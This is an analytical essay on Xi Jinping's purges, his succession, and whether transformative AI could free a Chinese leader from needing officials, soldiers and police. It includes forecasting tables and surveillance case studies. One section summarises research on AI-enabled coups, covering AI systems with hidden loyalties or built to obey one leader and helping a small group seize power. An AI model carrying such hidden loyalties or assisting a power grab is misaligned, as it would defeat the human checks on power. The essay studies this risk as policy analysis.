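The plenum also adopted a resolution on Party discipline, and Xi explained the draft to the members. It calls for leadership teams to follow their decision-making rules strictly and for closer regulation of how "first-in-command" officials use their power. These demands would limit Xi if they applied to him, but, as with the 2021 opinion on supervising chiefs, they apply to the chiefs below him. The same passage calls for stronger centralised leadership, and the communiqué announces a new branch of doctrine, "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building".

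### What three explanations predict

Analysts attribute the purges to real corruption, Xi's wish to break up rival networks, or his loss of trust in his own appointees. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

| | Corruption | Rival networks | Distrust of his own appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who falls | People who handled contracts and promotions, whatever their ties to Xi | People whose careers depended on someone other than Xi | People Xi promoted, including close aides |
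| What the texts allege | Bribery | Factions and disloyalty | Disloyalty or failure to carry out his plans |
| What happens next | Competent outsiders fill the posts | Xi's followers fill the posts and the purge ends | Posts stay empty or go to investigators, and the purge continues |

Corruption fits the early cases well. The Rocket Force had been spending heavily on new missiles and silos, and the two defence ministers had held posts that gave them influence over such contracts. The careers of the civilians expelled in 2026 also suggest corruption. Lei Fanpei and Yuan Jie had headed state companies that build rockets and missiles, and Yu Jianfeng had headed the state nuclear corporation. Ma Xingrui had led a large aerospace company before he went into provincial politics.

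The campaign also reaches many people who could not threaten Xi. Infobae reports that the discipline authorities punished 680,000 people between January and September 2026, of whom only 105 held provincial or ministerial rank or higher. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish China specialist quoted in the report, thinks the steady flow of cases reveals a deep-rooted problem. In his view, the campaign is not only about removing opponents, though it may also serve to neutralise networks.

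Corruption does much less to explain who was purged and when. If many generals had paid for promotions or taken money from contractors, investigators could have built a true case against almost any of them, so someone still had to decide which cases to open. Zhang Youxia ran weapons purchasing before Li Shangfu did, yet he outlasted Li by more than two years.

Rivalry between networks explains the order of events better. Nye suggests that Xi probably let his protégés He Weidong and Miao Hua target the network around Zhang Youxia. Zhang reportedly retaliated with evidence of their crimes. Xi then abandoned his protégés and, once they were gone, removed Zhang too. This would explain why both sides fell within months of each other, and it would mean that the networks were rivals of each other more than of Xi. But Nye names no source for Zhang's retaliation.

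### What the army newspaper accused Zhang Youxia of

The Jamestown Foundation's *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* compares the *PLA Daily* editorials on Zhang and He Weidong, each published the day after the purge was announced, and finds four political and three military differences. It infers that Zhang and Liu Zhenli openly defied Xi's directives on military affairs.

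A commentary of 31 January admitted that the purge could cause short-term difficulties and told everyone in the army to treat the Party's strategic plans as a consensus. Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* says that articles about He had contained nothing similar, and takes this as a sign that Zhang disagreed with Xi about how to build up the forces.

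Other analysts stress different charges. *What Zhang Youxia's Purge Could Mean for China's 21st Party Congress* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's RSIS, finds accusations of faction-building in the same texts. Erickson (2026), in *Zhang Youxia's Road(s) to Removal Under Xi*, notes that the official charge was corruption but thinks two other causes fit the case: Zhang had his own network of clients, and he fell short of, or questioned, Xi's goals for the army's 2027 centenary.

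The claim that Zhang defied Xi is plausible but unproven. Comparing two editorials from the same newspaper on the same kind of occasion is a better method than interpreting a single slogan. But the editorials appeared three months apart, different people may have drafted them, and the leadership had a strong incentive to present Zhang in whatever way best justified his removal.

If this were true, the country's most senior officer would have told Xi, on a question within his own job, that a plan was wrong or could not be carried out in time. He then lost that job, so the military commission would have failed the test of whether members can refuse Xi and keep their jobs for a year.

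### Why distrust fits the later cases best

Most of the purged officials owed their last promotion to Xi. Nye lists eight, including the former foreign minister Qin Gang and Liu Zhenli, and says Xi handpicked them all. The October list also includes Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since the 2000s, when Xi led Zhejiang province, and had later run the military commission's general office. His inclusion suggests that the purge was not limited to other people's networks.

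According to EFE's summary, Brookings' *Xi's party* (2026), by the China analysts Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias, similarly argues that Xi will find it hard to assemble a team he trusts for the 2027 congress because he has turned the campaign on his own allies. They write that replacing these men will not restore the trust.

The October plenum could have filled the empty posts on the military commission, but its communiqué mentions no new members, which also suggests that Xi distrusts his generals. The one general it promoted, Zhang Shengmin, is also a deputy secretary of the Party's discipline commission, according to Caixin. At 68 he has reached the age at which Politburo members used to retire, which makes him a safe choice for a leader who fears ambitious generals. But Xi may simply be leaving the posts empty until next year's congress, which will choose a whole new commission.

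Joseph Torigian argues that prestige, damaging information and armed force decide power struggles. This helps to explain why loyal service did not protect these men. By that standard, a respected general with troops and clients is dangerous to a leader whatever his intentions, while an investigator who has files but no troops is useful. In November 2026 Torigian discussed the purges with Czin and the host, Ryan Hass, on the Brookings podcast episode *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026). He compared Xi's view of Party politics with Mao's and with that of Xi's father, whom Mao had purged. Brookings' introduction to the episode calls the scale of the purges unprecedented since Mao.

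Nye goes further and argues that Xi purges mainly to show that he can dispose of anyone. This is difficult to test, because any dismissal would confirm it. The distrust explanation is easier to test, because it will look much weaker if Xi appoints several experienced commanders to the commission in 2027 and leaves them there.

Corruption probably explains where the purge began and what investigators could charge people with, but distrust better explains why it spread to Xi's own men and has not stopped. The communiqué declared that serious dangers hidden in the Party, the state and the military had been removed, yet less than four weeks later the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining.

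### What the purges cost Xi

The purges are strong evidence that no institution protects its members from Xi, but much weaker evidence that he gets what he wants. Infobae reports that Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society warn against confusing his dominance with omnipotence, because a party of about 100 million members is hard to control.

In a speech that *Qiushi* published in October 2026, Xi himself complained that some directives are carried out wrongly or not at all, and he criticised officials who proclaim their loyalty and then do as they like. He had been in charge for almost fourteen years by then, and most of the senior officials in question had been appointed under him.

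China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes the same paradox in the army. Xi can remove powerful subordinates, yet the military bureaucracy ignored his earlier demands for professionalism. Many key posts are now vacant or held by less experienced officers, which has probably set back his plans for the forces.

Fear of being purged also makes officers less likely to tell Xi about problems. Suppose a colonel in charge of a missile brigade discovers that some of his launchers do not work. If he reports it, investigators will ask who accepted the equipment, and he may have signed for it himself. If he keeps quiet, he is safe unless there is a war. A few years ago he might have told a superior he trusted, who could have had the launchers repaired without fuss, but that superior now has the same reason to keep quiet. Xi therefore receives a report that the brigade is ready.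 When he learns otherwise, he has grounds for another purge, which would give other officers more reason to hide problems.

Frightened people report on one another, so Xi probably receives more accusations than before. He may learn from them who took money, but seldom whether an operation would succeed. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were among the officers with the knowledge and standing to tell him that. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) describes the commission that remains as an extension of Xi's will rather than a place where military decisions are debated.

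### A military commission with a share in controlling AI

The Central Military Commission would be the obvious body to share control of AI-enabled forces with Xi. If the Party required a majority of the commission to agree before any AI system could direct drones or missiles, Xi would have needed the votes of three of his six colleagues in 2022. He would now need only one, from a general who has been promoted twice in about a year under his leadership.

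If Zhang Shengmin refused, Xi could have the Politburo expel him and let a later plenum confirm the decision, as it did with the 33. Xi would then be the only member left to vote, even though the rule would still be in force and nobody would have broken it.

A larger commission would not solve this by itself, because the commission had all its members when the purges began and still lost five of them. Members could hold Xi to such a rule only if he could not remove them before they voted, and no post in the Party now gives them that protection.

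## Xi's succession and the timing of transformative AI

Xi Jinping is 73 and has named no heir. The next Party congress is due in autumn 2027, and most observers expect him to take a fourth five-year term there. Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Xi clearly intends to. Tatlow and Feng also expect a fourth term if his health holds (*China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, 2026). He would be 79 when it ended in 2032.

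Who controls Chinese AI may therefore depend partly on when transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives. If it arrives by 2030, Xi will probably be in office to use it. If it takes until the mid-2040s, he almost certainly will not be, and how the Party replaces him will matter more than any change he has made to its rules.

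### Chen Jining's fall

On 24 November 2026, the authorities announced that they were investigating Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) reported this in two sentences and mentioned only suspected violations of discipline and law.

Chen, an environmental engineer with a doctorate from Imperial College London, had been president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing before he moved to Shanghai in 2022. Jiang Zemin, Xi and the present premier, Li Qiang, all ran Shanghai before they joined the top leadership. According to The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026), observers had thought Chen a good candidate for the Politburo Standing Committee in 2027. In October 2025, the political scientist Daniel Mattingly called him a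 potential successor who might take over in 2032.

Yang's *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum* (2026) quotes Mattingly's remark and argues that Chen's greatest liability was being so well placed to succeed Xi. IANS's *Chinese President Xi Jinping's grip on power puts potential successors at risk* (2026) summarises a similar argument from *The Diplomat*. Tatlow and Feng instead point to Chen's loss of a patron. Chen belonged to a network of Tsinghua officials led by Chen Xi, a former head of the Party's personnel department, who retired in the summer amid questions about his own political safety. Intelligence Online's *Chen Jining, première victime d'une nouvelle vague de purges* (2026) connects the case to an overhaul of the system that Xi wants to finish before the congress, and reports that well-informed people in Beijing were not surprised. Bishop, who had been hearing a rumour about the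 Party secretary of Chongqing instead, was surprised and wrote that nobody knew what Chen had done.

There is little evidence that Xi removed a rival heir. Three other members of this Politburo had already fallen, and none of them was a leading candidate to succeed Xi, so the fourth case does not need a special explanation. Outsiders also put Chen on the list of heirs, and they have a poor record of predicting Xi's successor. In 2017 *Foreign Policy* reported that Xi had already chosen Chen Min'er, who has never reached the Standing Committee.

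The choice of Chen Jining's replacement as Shanghai party secretary may be more informative about Xi's succession than Chen's removal. Xi got the same post in March 2007 because the authorities had removed the previous secretary for corruption, and he joined the Politburo Standing Committee that autumn.

### Who could take over

The general secretary must come from the Standing Committee, so if Xi died this winter, its six other members would be the obvious candidates. The assessments below draw on IntelliNews' *What comes after Xi?*, Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* and Lowy Institute's *After Xi*.

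| Member | Age reached in 2027 | In his favour | Against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang, premier | 68 | Runs the ministries, worked for Xi in Zhejiang | Few ties to the army |
| Zhao Leji, head of the legislature | 70 | Used to lead the discipline commission | Seen mainly as a bureaucrat |
| Wang Huning, chief ideologue | 72 | Shaped the Party's doctrine | Has never governed anything |
| Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff | 72 | Oversees the leaders' paperwork and bodyguards | Age |
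| Ding Xuexiang, executive vice-premier | 65 | Youngest of the six, long trusted by Xi | No province or army post on his record |
| Li Xi, head of the discipline commission | 71 | Directs the investigators | Age |

Ding is the only one who will still be under the old retirement age of 68 at the congress. He also heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, so he knows more about AI policy than most of his rivals. If Xi died or fell seriously ill in the next year or two, Ding would be a plausible choice, perhaps as a compromise between stronger men.

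Ding Xuexiang's chances of succeeding Xi get worse the longer Xi stays. Ding will turn 70 in 2032, whereas Xi joined the Standing Committee at 54 and became leader at 59. Ding has spent much of his career as an aide, and IntelliNews doubts that he or any of his colleagues has the stature to take over smoothly. Hu Jintao and Xi both served as vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission before they became leader. If Ding got that post in 2027, it would be much better evidence that he might succeed Xi than anything in his record now.

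An heir for 2032 would more naturally be someone in his fifties, and nobody that young is on the Standing Committee. Such a person would have to join it at the coming congress to get even the five years of preparation that Xi had.

### Why naming an heir is dangerous, and so is not naming one

If Xi announced at the 2027 congress that a colleague would succeed him in 2032, officials would start to seek the heir's favor, since he would decide their promotions from then on. This would happen even if the heir did nothing disloyal. In a crisis, people who wanted Xi gone would no longer have to agree on a replacement, because Xi would already have named one.

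Asia Society adds that the choice of an heir would divide Xi's own followers. Those close to the heir would gain and the others, some of whom hold important posts, would lose. Choosing an outsider would avoid favouring one group but might unite all of them against him.

Retirement is also risky for Xi. Research by Alexandre Debs and H. E. Goemans, cited by the Lowy Institute, found that 41 per cent of autocrats were exiled, jailed or dead within a year of leaving office, compared with 7 per cent of democratic leaders. Jiang and Hu retired safely, but Xi has made far more enemies. The Lowy Institute argues that Xi can retire safely only if he can install a successor who will protect him, but that if he is strong enough to do so, he can also stay in power.

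Leaving the succession open also carries risks. Ambitious colleagues who don't know when their turn will come have more reason to seize power early. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that succession rules protect dictators from coups because they give some of the elite a reason to wait. An heir chosen at the last minute also has little time to build support. Mao Zedong settled on Hua Guofeng five months before he died, and Hua lasted barely two years as paramount leader.

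The eighteenth-century emperor Yongzheng tried to escape the dilemma by naming his heir in a secret document to be opened at his death. Xi could do the same, or may already have. Secrecy would stop officials from gathering around the heir, but it would also leave him with few followers at the start, and his rivals could question the document.

Past Chinese leaders mostly protected themselves at the expense of their heirs. Mao destroyed Liu Shaoqi and turned on Lin Biao, and Deng Xiaoping removed Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Ajirotutu and colleagues note that no supreme leader since 1949 has been permanently brought down, while the second-ranking man often has. Given that history, Xi will probably keep postponing the choice of a successor. Even in a book about why the Party has lasted so long, *The Communist Party of China*, Hillman and Ji (2025) count succession as an inherent weakness of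 one-party rule.

### What the rules provide if Xi dies or falls ill

If Xi died, the Central Committee would elect a new general secretary at a plenum. The Politburo convenes plenums, but the general secretary convenes the Politburo, and the Party constitution does not name anyone to do it in his place.

Asia Society suggests a way round this. Cai Qi runs the Secretariat, the Politburo's working body, and would probably be among the first to know that Xi was dead. He could argue that the Secretariat may call a Politburo meeting. A majority of the Politburo (13 of 24) could then summon a plenum, which needs a majority of the Central Committee present (103 of 205). If only 103 attended, 52 of them could in theory choose China's leader. The plenum of October 2026 apparently left 14 seats empty, and if empty seats do not count, the number falls to 49. In practice the winner would want near-unanimity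 and the support of the army, the police and the newspapers.

If the presidency falls vacant, the vice-president succeeds automatically. If both posts are vacant, the head of the legislature's standing committee acts as president until the legislature elects a new one. The presidency brings little power of its own because the president acts on decisions of the legislature and its standing committee.

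The rules are least detailed on command of the army. Under the Party constitution, the Central Committee decides who sits on the Central Military Commission. The published text does not make the new general secretary the commission's chairman, provide for an acting chairman, or specify who may give orders until a plenum meets. The Lowy Institute assumes that one person would get both posts, although from 2002 to 2004 Hu was general secretary while Jiang chaired the commission.

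This gap matters more after the purges, because Xi's only remaining colleague on the commission is General Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline. The rules do not specify whether a lone vice-chairman could give the missile force any orders. The army presumably has secret plans for this, but outsiders cannot tell whether senior politicians would accept them.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, China faces no succession crisis because leaders after Deng have kept the army out of power struggles and governed well enough to give it no reason to intervene. The 2012 handover gives this view limited support, since Xi had been known as Hu's successor for five years and the army did not have to choose between rival claimants.

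A stroke that incapacitated Xi would be harder to deal with than his death. The Party constitution has no procedure for declaring a general secretary unfit, and the vice-president can exercise a living president's powers only "when so entrusted by the president", which would be impossible if Xi were unconscious. Officials would also be afraid to act too soon, in case Xi recovered. Stalin took almost five days to die in March 1953. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, cursed Stalin when his condition worsened, but fell to his knees and kissed his hand when he seemed to recover.

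### When transformative AI might arrive

Published forecasts rarely use the definition of transformative AI given above. Most predict what AI systems will be able to do, and a system might be able to do most human work for years before the economy changed much.

The shortest forecasts come from AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that "powerful AI" might be one or two years away, though it could take much longer. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos the same month that there was about a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human by the end of the decade.

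In early 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that general AI would arrive in the early 2030s. To qualify, a single system must pass several tests, including holding a long conversation with expert judges and assembling a model car.

The sceptics include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy but expect this to take decades, because firms, laws and habits change slowly however good the models are. Their forecast is about AI's effects rather than its abilities, so it is closer to the definition used here and does not strictly contradict Hassabis.

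AI advanced quickly during the rest of 2026, and some of these people would probably now give earlier dates.

### How likely Xi is to be in office when it arrives

A rough calculation can combine the two questions. It divides the future at the Party congresses, multiplies the probability that transformative AI arrives in each period by the probability that Xi is in power then, and adds up the results:

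P(Xi in power at arrival) = Σ P(arrival in period) × P(Xi in power in period)

The figures are illustrative. The risk of death comes from United States Social Security Administration life tables, in which a man's chance of dying within a year is about 3 per cent at 73, 6 per cent at 80 and 10 per cent at 85. Xi's doctors may help him beat these averages, but the Lowy Institute notes that he has been a smoker and is overweight.

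The other inputs are guesses. If alive, Xi has an assumed 95 per cent chance of staying on at the 2027 congress, 60 per cent in 2032 and 50 per cent in 2037. Midway between the 2032 and 2037 congresses, for example, he has a 68 per cent chance of being alive, so his chance of being in power is 0.68 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 39 per cent. The short forecast is loosely based on the laboratory leaders' views, and the long one is between the Metaculus forecast and those of the sceptics.

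| Period | Xi in power | Short forecast: AI arrives | ...with Xi in power | Long forecast: AI arrives | ...with Xi in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now to autumn 2027 | 99% | 10% | 9.9% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Autumn 2027 to autumn 2032 | 85% | 55% | 46.8% | 14% | 11.9% |
| Autumn 2032 to autumn 2037 | 39% | 20% | 7.8% | 20% | 7.8% |
| Autumn 2037 to autumn 2042 | 13% | 7% | 0.9% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Later or never | 0% | 8% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
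| Total | | 100% | **65%** | 100% | **23%** |

On the short forecast, Xi will probably be in power when transformative AI arrives. On the long one, he probably will not. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 23% |
| Xi's risk of death is half as high | 70% | 27% |
| Xi's risk of death is twice as high | 57% | 18% |
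| 80% chance of staying on in 2027 | 56% | 20% |
| 90% chance of staying on in 2032 | 70% | 28% |
| 30% chance of staying on in 2032 | 61% | 18% |
| China gets the technology a year after others | 58% | 20% |

The estimated chance that Xi will be in charge when transformative AI arrives depends most on the AI forecast. Replacing the short forecast with the long one lowers that chance by 42 percentage points, while no other change moves it by more than nine. Research on AI timelines is therefore more useful for this estimate than rumours about his health.

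The calculation leaves out a coup or forced resignation between congresses, which makes the totals slightly too high. It also treats Xi's tenure and AI progress as independent, but AI could lead to better medicine that keeps him alive longer, or cause mass unemployment that turns the elite against him.

### Who would control AI in each order of events

If transformative AI arrives while Xi is secure, he would plausibly control it personally, in that he would set its goals and could dismiss anyone involved. He would still need someone to run the most capable systems, who would soon look like an heir because every ministry and general would want that person's help. Xi would then face the successor's dilemma again. He would probably divide the job among several people who distrust one another, much as Ding, Cai and others already divide responsibility for AI policy. This would protect Xi but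 make the systems harder to run well.

During a contested succession, control would probably go to whoever could physically reach the machines and the people who run them. In 2024, Asia Society judged that officials who knew Xi from his years in Fujian province were best placed to use force in a succession. They included Cai Qi, who oversees the leaders' bodyguards; Wang Xiaohong, the police minister; and two generals, He Weidong and Miao Hua, whom the Party has since expelled. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, belongs to a different group of officials, who worked with Xi in Zhejiang and include Li Qiang.

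If Xi had a stroke while a state data centre was running a system that could search every senior official's messages, Cai's office might order the engineers to find out which Politburo members were talking to each other. The premier's office might then tell them to stop. No published rule determines which order the engineers should obey. They might follow whichever side had guards in the building, or report a technical fault and wait. For a few days, neither Xi nor the Party's institutions would effectively control the system, and whoever took it over could learn how his rivals planned to vote.

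Transformative AI is unlikely to arrive during a succession struggle that lasts only a year. Its chance of arriving in any one year between the next two congresses is about 11 per cent under the short forecast and about 3 per cent under the long one. But the transformation may take several years, in which case a succession could easily happen during it.

Once the succession is settled, the new leader would have Xi's offices but not his personal authority. Asia Society expects him to share power, at least at first, with other networks of Xi's former followers. The Standing Committee would then have its best chance of controlling AI collectively, because some of its members would have followers whom the new leader could not easily remove. That chance might not last. Xi became the party's "core" less than four years after taking over, so if transformative AI arrived in the successor's second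 term, he might already be as dominant as Xi is now.

Xi could also retire only in part. The Lowy Institute suggests that he might hand over the Party leadership in 2027 or 2032 and keep the military commission, as Jiang did. The new general secretary would then direct the regulators and most of the companies, while Xi commanded the army's AI. If the two men disagreed about a system that both the companies and the army used, its engineers would again take orders from two offices.

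## Whether AI would free a Chinese leader from dependence on officials

Every ruler depends on other people. When Xi Jinping wants a general arrested, he needs investigators to build the case, guards to make the arrest and editors to announce it. If enough of these people refused at the same time, he could not rule. AI might reduce this dependence by doing their work.

As of late 2026, AI can do much of the work of clerks and surveillance staff, but it can replace very few of the people who could remove a Chinese leader, such as the officers who command his guards. A leader who relies on AI also has to trust the people who run it.

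### Why supporters stay loyal

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, a model of how rulers keep their supporters. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he must keep. He rewards the coalition with private goods, such as posts and contracts, and can also pay for public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose he has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If he has ten supporters, he can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. If he has 100, he could give each only $10, so they would rather have the public good.

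A rival can promise a leader's supporters more than they get now, but once in power he can drop them for people he trusts more. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) puts a defector's chance of a lasting place under the new leader at W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. An established leader has already removed the people he did not want, so his remaining supporters are fairly safe with him.

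One can treat the 24 members of China's 2022 Politburo as the winning coalition and the 376 members and alternates of the Central Committee as the selectorate. A defector's chance of a lasting place in the coalition is then 24/376, or about 6 per cent. If AI let leaders rule with a coalition of eight, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

An invented example shows how this affects the price of loyalty. The leader has 240 units of money and favours to give out each year, and a rival would have the same. In his first year the rival can offer all of it to his coalition, which is 240/W each. After that he would pay his supporters the same yearly reward, x, as the present leader does, and anyone he dropped would get nothing. If officials value all later years together at four times the first year, they stay loyal when:

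x + 4x ≥ 240/W + 4 × (W/S) × x

The left side is what a supporter gets by staying, and the right side is what he can expect from defecting. The table gives the smallest reward that keeps him loyal.

| Winning coalition, out of 376 | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Reward per supporter | Share of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 50% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 24 | 6% | 2.1 | 21% |
| 8 | 2% | 6.1 | 20% |

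In this model, a smaller coalition costs a leader less in total to keep loyal, because a defector takes a bigger risk. But cutting the coalition from 24 people to eight saves less than 1 per cent of the budget, since a rival can offer each of the eight three times as much. A Chinese leader therefore already has nearly all the advantage of a small coalition. Cutting it to eight would also leave a rival fewer people to win over.

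How safe supporters feel under the present leader matters more. The calculation assumes that they are certain to keep their places. If they thought the chance was only 50 per cent, the leader would have to spend 36 per cent of his budget, instead of 21 per cent, on a coalition of 24. The purges have probably made Xi's supporters less certain. A plan to replace them with AI would do the same if they saw it coming, and he would have to spend more on their loyalty while he still needed it.

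Illness has a similar effect, because a leader who dies can no longer reward supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders who were likely to die soon were much more likely to be overthrown, especially where the winning coalition was small.

### Who belongs to the coalition in China

Shirk had already applied the word "selectorate" to China in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993). In her account, reformist leaders made deals with the provinces over tax revenue to win provincial officials' support against hardliners and the central bureaucracy. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) reports a critic's objection that she had left out the Party elders and the army.

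The same objection applies to the example of the 24 Politburo members and the 376 full and alternate members of the Central Committee. Alternates cannot vote for the top leaders. Xi has lost four members of the 2022 Politburo and stayed in power, so he did not need those four. But he probably could not stay in power if the commanders of his bodyguards and of the troops around Beijing turned against him together, whether or not they sit on either body.

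Gallagher and Hanson also doubt that coalition size explains much. The data behind the theory gave China, Vietnam and North Korea the same values for W and S in nearly every year, yet China grew rapidly while North Korea stayed poor. They think who the members are and what they want matters at least as much. If they are right, AI could change Chinese politics even if Xi needed as many people as before, because engineers and security officers would want different things than provincial secretaries do.

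### The argument that AI could replace the coalition

Selectorate theory assumes that a ruler always needs some people's support. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question this assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to keep the country running, and many attempts have failed because too few would help. If AI could do these jobs, a small group or even one person could take over.

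The paper "AI-Enabled Coups" warns mainly about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to systems far better than anyone else's. It recommends training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best ones.

Their paper is largely about how such a coup could happen even in a democracy. Xi already holds the top posts, so in China the equivalent would be a leader using AI to end his dependence on the Standing Committee, the army and the police. The remedies would be hard to apply there, because any body that could impose them on Xi answers to him.

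Sole access is less of a danger in China for now because the best published Chinese models are open, so the discipline commission, the ministries and the army can all run much the same ones. The danger would grow if the state built its models in a closed project like the one that produced the atomic bomb.

### What rulers need people for

| Task | What AI can do in late 2026 | What still needs people |
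|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Recognise faces, plan operations, guide drones | Arresting people, guarding buildings, holding a city, arming and repairing the machines |
| Surveillance | Read messages and follow faces in bulk | Recruiting informants, visiting homes, deciding what a warning means |
| Administration | Draft documents, check applications, write software | Settling disputes between agencies, getting reluctant officials to act |
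| Information | Compare records, find contradictions, summarise reports | Recording the truth in the first place |
| Expertise | Answer technical questions, write and check code | Running data centres, testing AI systems for hidden faults |

A ruler's survival depends most directly on coercion, and AI has replaced few of the people who carry it out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leaders replaced him and the army went in anyway, but the leaders would have been in serious trouble if most of the commanders had joined him. With drones, they would have had fewer people to persuade or threaten, but the operators, mechanics and armourers could still have refused. As far as is publicly known, no country has a force that could hold a capital city without soldiers or police.

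Paperwork is the easiest part of administration to automate. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state companies laid off more than 30 million people. Gallagher and Hanson describe how the authorities contained workers' anger through workplaces, official trade unions and neighbourhood committees, which often arranged back pay for strikers while the police arrested strike leaders. Today AI could calculate the back pay and probably identify the leaders from their messages. It would be much worse at persuading a worker to accept half of what he was owed, particularly if he knew that no official had bothered to visit him.

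### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence that AI helps the Chinese state control the public comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined records of protests and other unrest with government purchase contracts. According to ScienceBlog, the sample covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

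Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the technology worked, because weather affects whether people protest and the police cannot influence it. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Weather that normally leads to unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or more modern places being calmer.

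Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. AI replaced some police work but made the police more dependent on analysts. They also depended on the private firms that sold them the AI.

The study has limits as evidence about Xi's position. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their record of unrest comes from a database of news reports, so it would miss protests that censors kept out of the news, and places with heavy surveillance may also have heavy censorship. Most importantly, the study covers public unrest, and a general plotting against Xi would not need to protest in public, where cameras could recognise him.

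In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on labour. He estimates that about 1 per cent of the population, perhaps as many as 15 million people, serve as informants. The Party can find them because it has branches in villages, workplaces and universities. An informant can report a lecturer's bitter joke over dinner, which no camera would have picked up.

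Much of Pei's evidence is older than today's language models, which can process far more messages than any network of informants. But the models have no access to conversations between people who have left their phones at home. Senior officials know better than most citizens what the police can monitor, so informants probably remain especially important for watching them.

### How officials resisted a system that watched them

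The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal control bodies built an AI system called Zero Trust to catch corrupt officials. According to South China Morning Post's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (February 2019), which is based largely on unnamed researchers, the system could search more than 150 government databases and map an official's family and friends. If an official's savings jumped or a relative bid for a public contract, it calculated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when that chance was high enough. Discipline staff spent many hours marking suspicious patterns in data by hand to train it.

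The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom got a warning or a minor punishment and kept their jobs. That is well under 1 per cent of the more than 1.4 million people the Party is thought to have disciplined in those years. The trial covered only 30 fairly poor and isolated counties and cities. A researcher said they had kept it small to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials.

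The system still met resistance. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, switched it off. Elsewhere, officials objected that no law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. A discipline official in Jiangxi province said nobody was willing to hand over data, but that people usually complied "with a bit of pressure". The researchers saw little hope of using the system nationwide.

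Since then the leadership has pushed harder. Fengjie, a county in Chongqing, had run a platform since 2021 that checked spending in 392 villages and neighbourhoods. Its discipline chief, Huang Wei, told Chongqing Daily (2024) that the biggest difficulty was that departments' data could not be shared. When the county built a new system in 2023, the discipline commission called the departments to several meetings and told them to stop treating data as their private plot. A city-wide data system then gave the commission access.

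*AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Xi asked the national discipline commission for new oversight methods to detect corruption quickly, and the commission promised to use technology more. Soon afterwards, the state planning agency and seven other bodies published guidelines for using AI to detect rigged bids for public contracts. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case in Zhejiang province in which investigators detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state assets, after an AI system flagged several projects. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

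Some of the larger claims have little support. *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, a blog post by Xiong, reports that investigators confirmed 73 per cent of 198,000 alerts in Zhejiang, but it cites no source. Even if the figures are right, investigators would still have had to check more than 50,000 false alarms. RSIS reports that DeepSeek's model exposed a bribery network of 20 shell companies in 72 hours, also without citing a source. Its other example is more modest but better documented. Investigators in the city of Suihua used the model to find that three dead people were still receiving old-age subsidies.

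The centre has apparently become better at making local officials hand over data. But Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan (2026) report in a Chinese university journal that conflicts between digital rules and the way organisations work are strengthening the barriers between those organisations.

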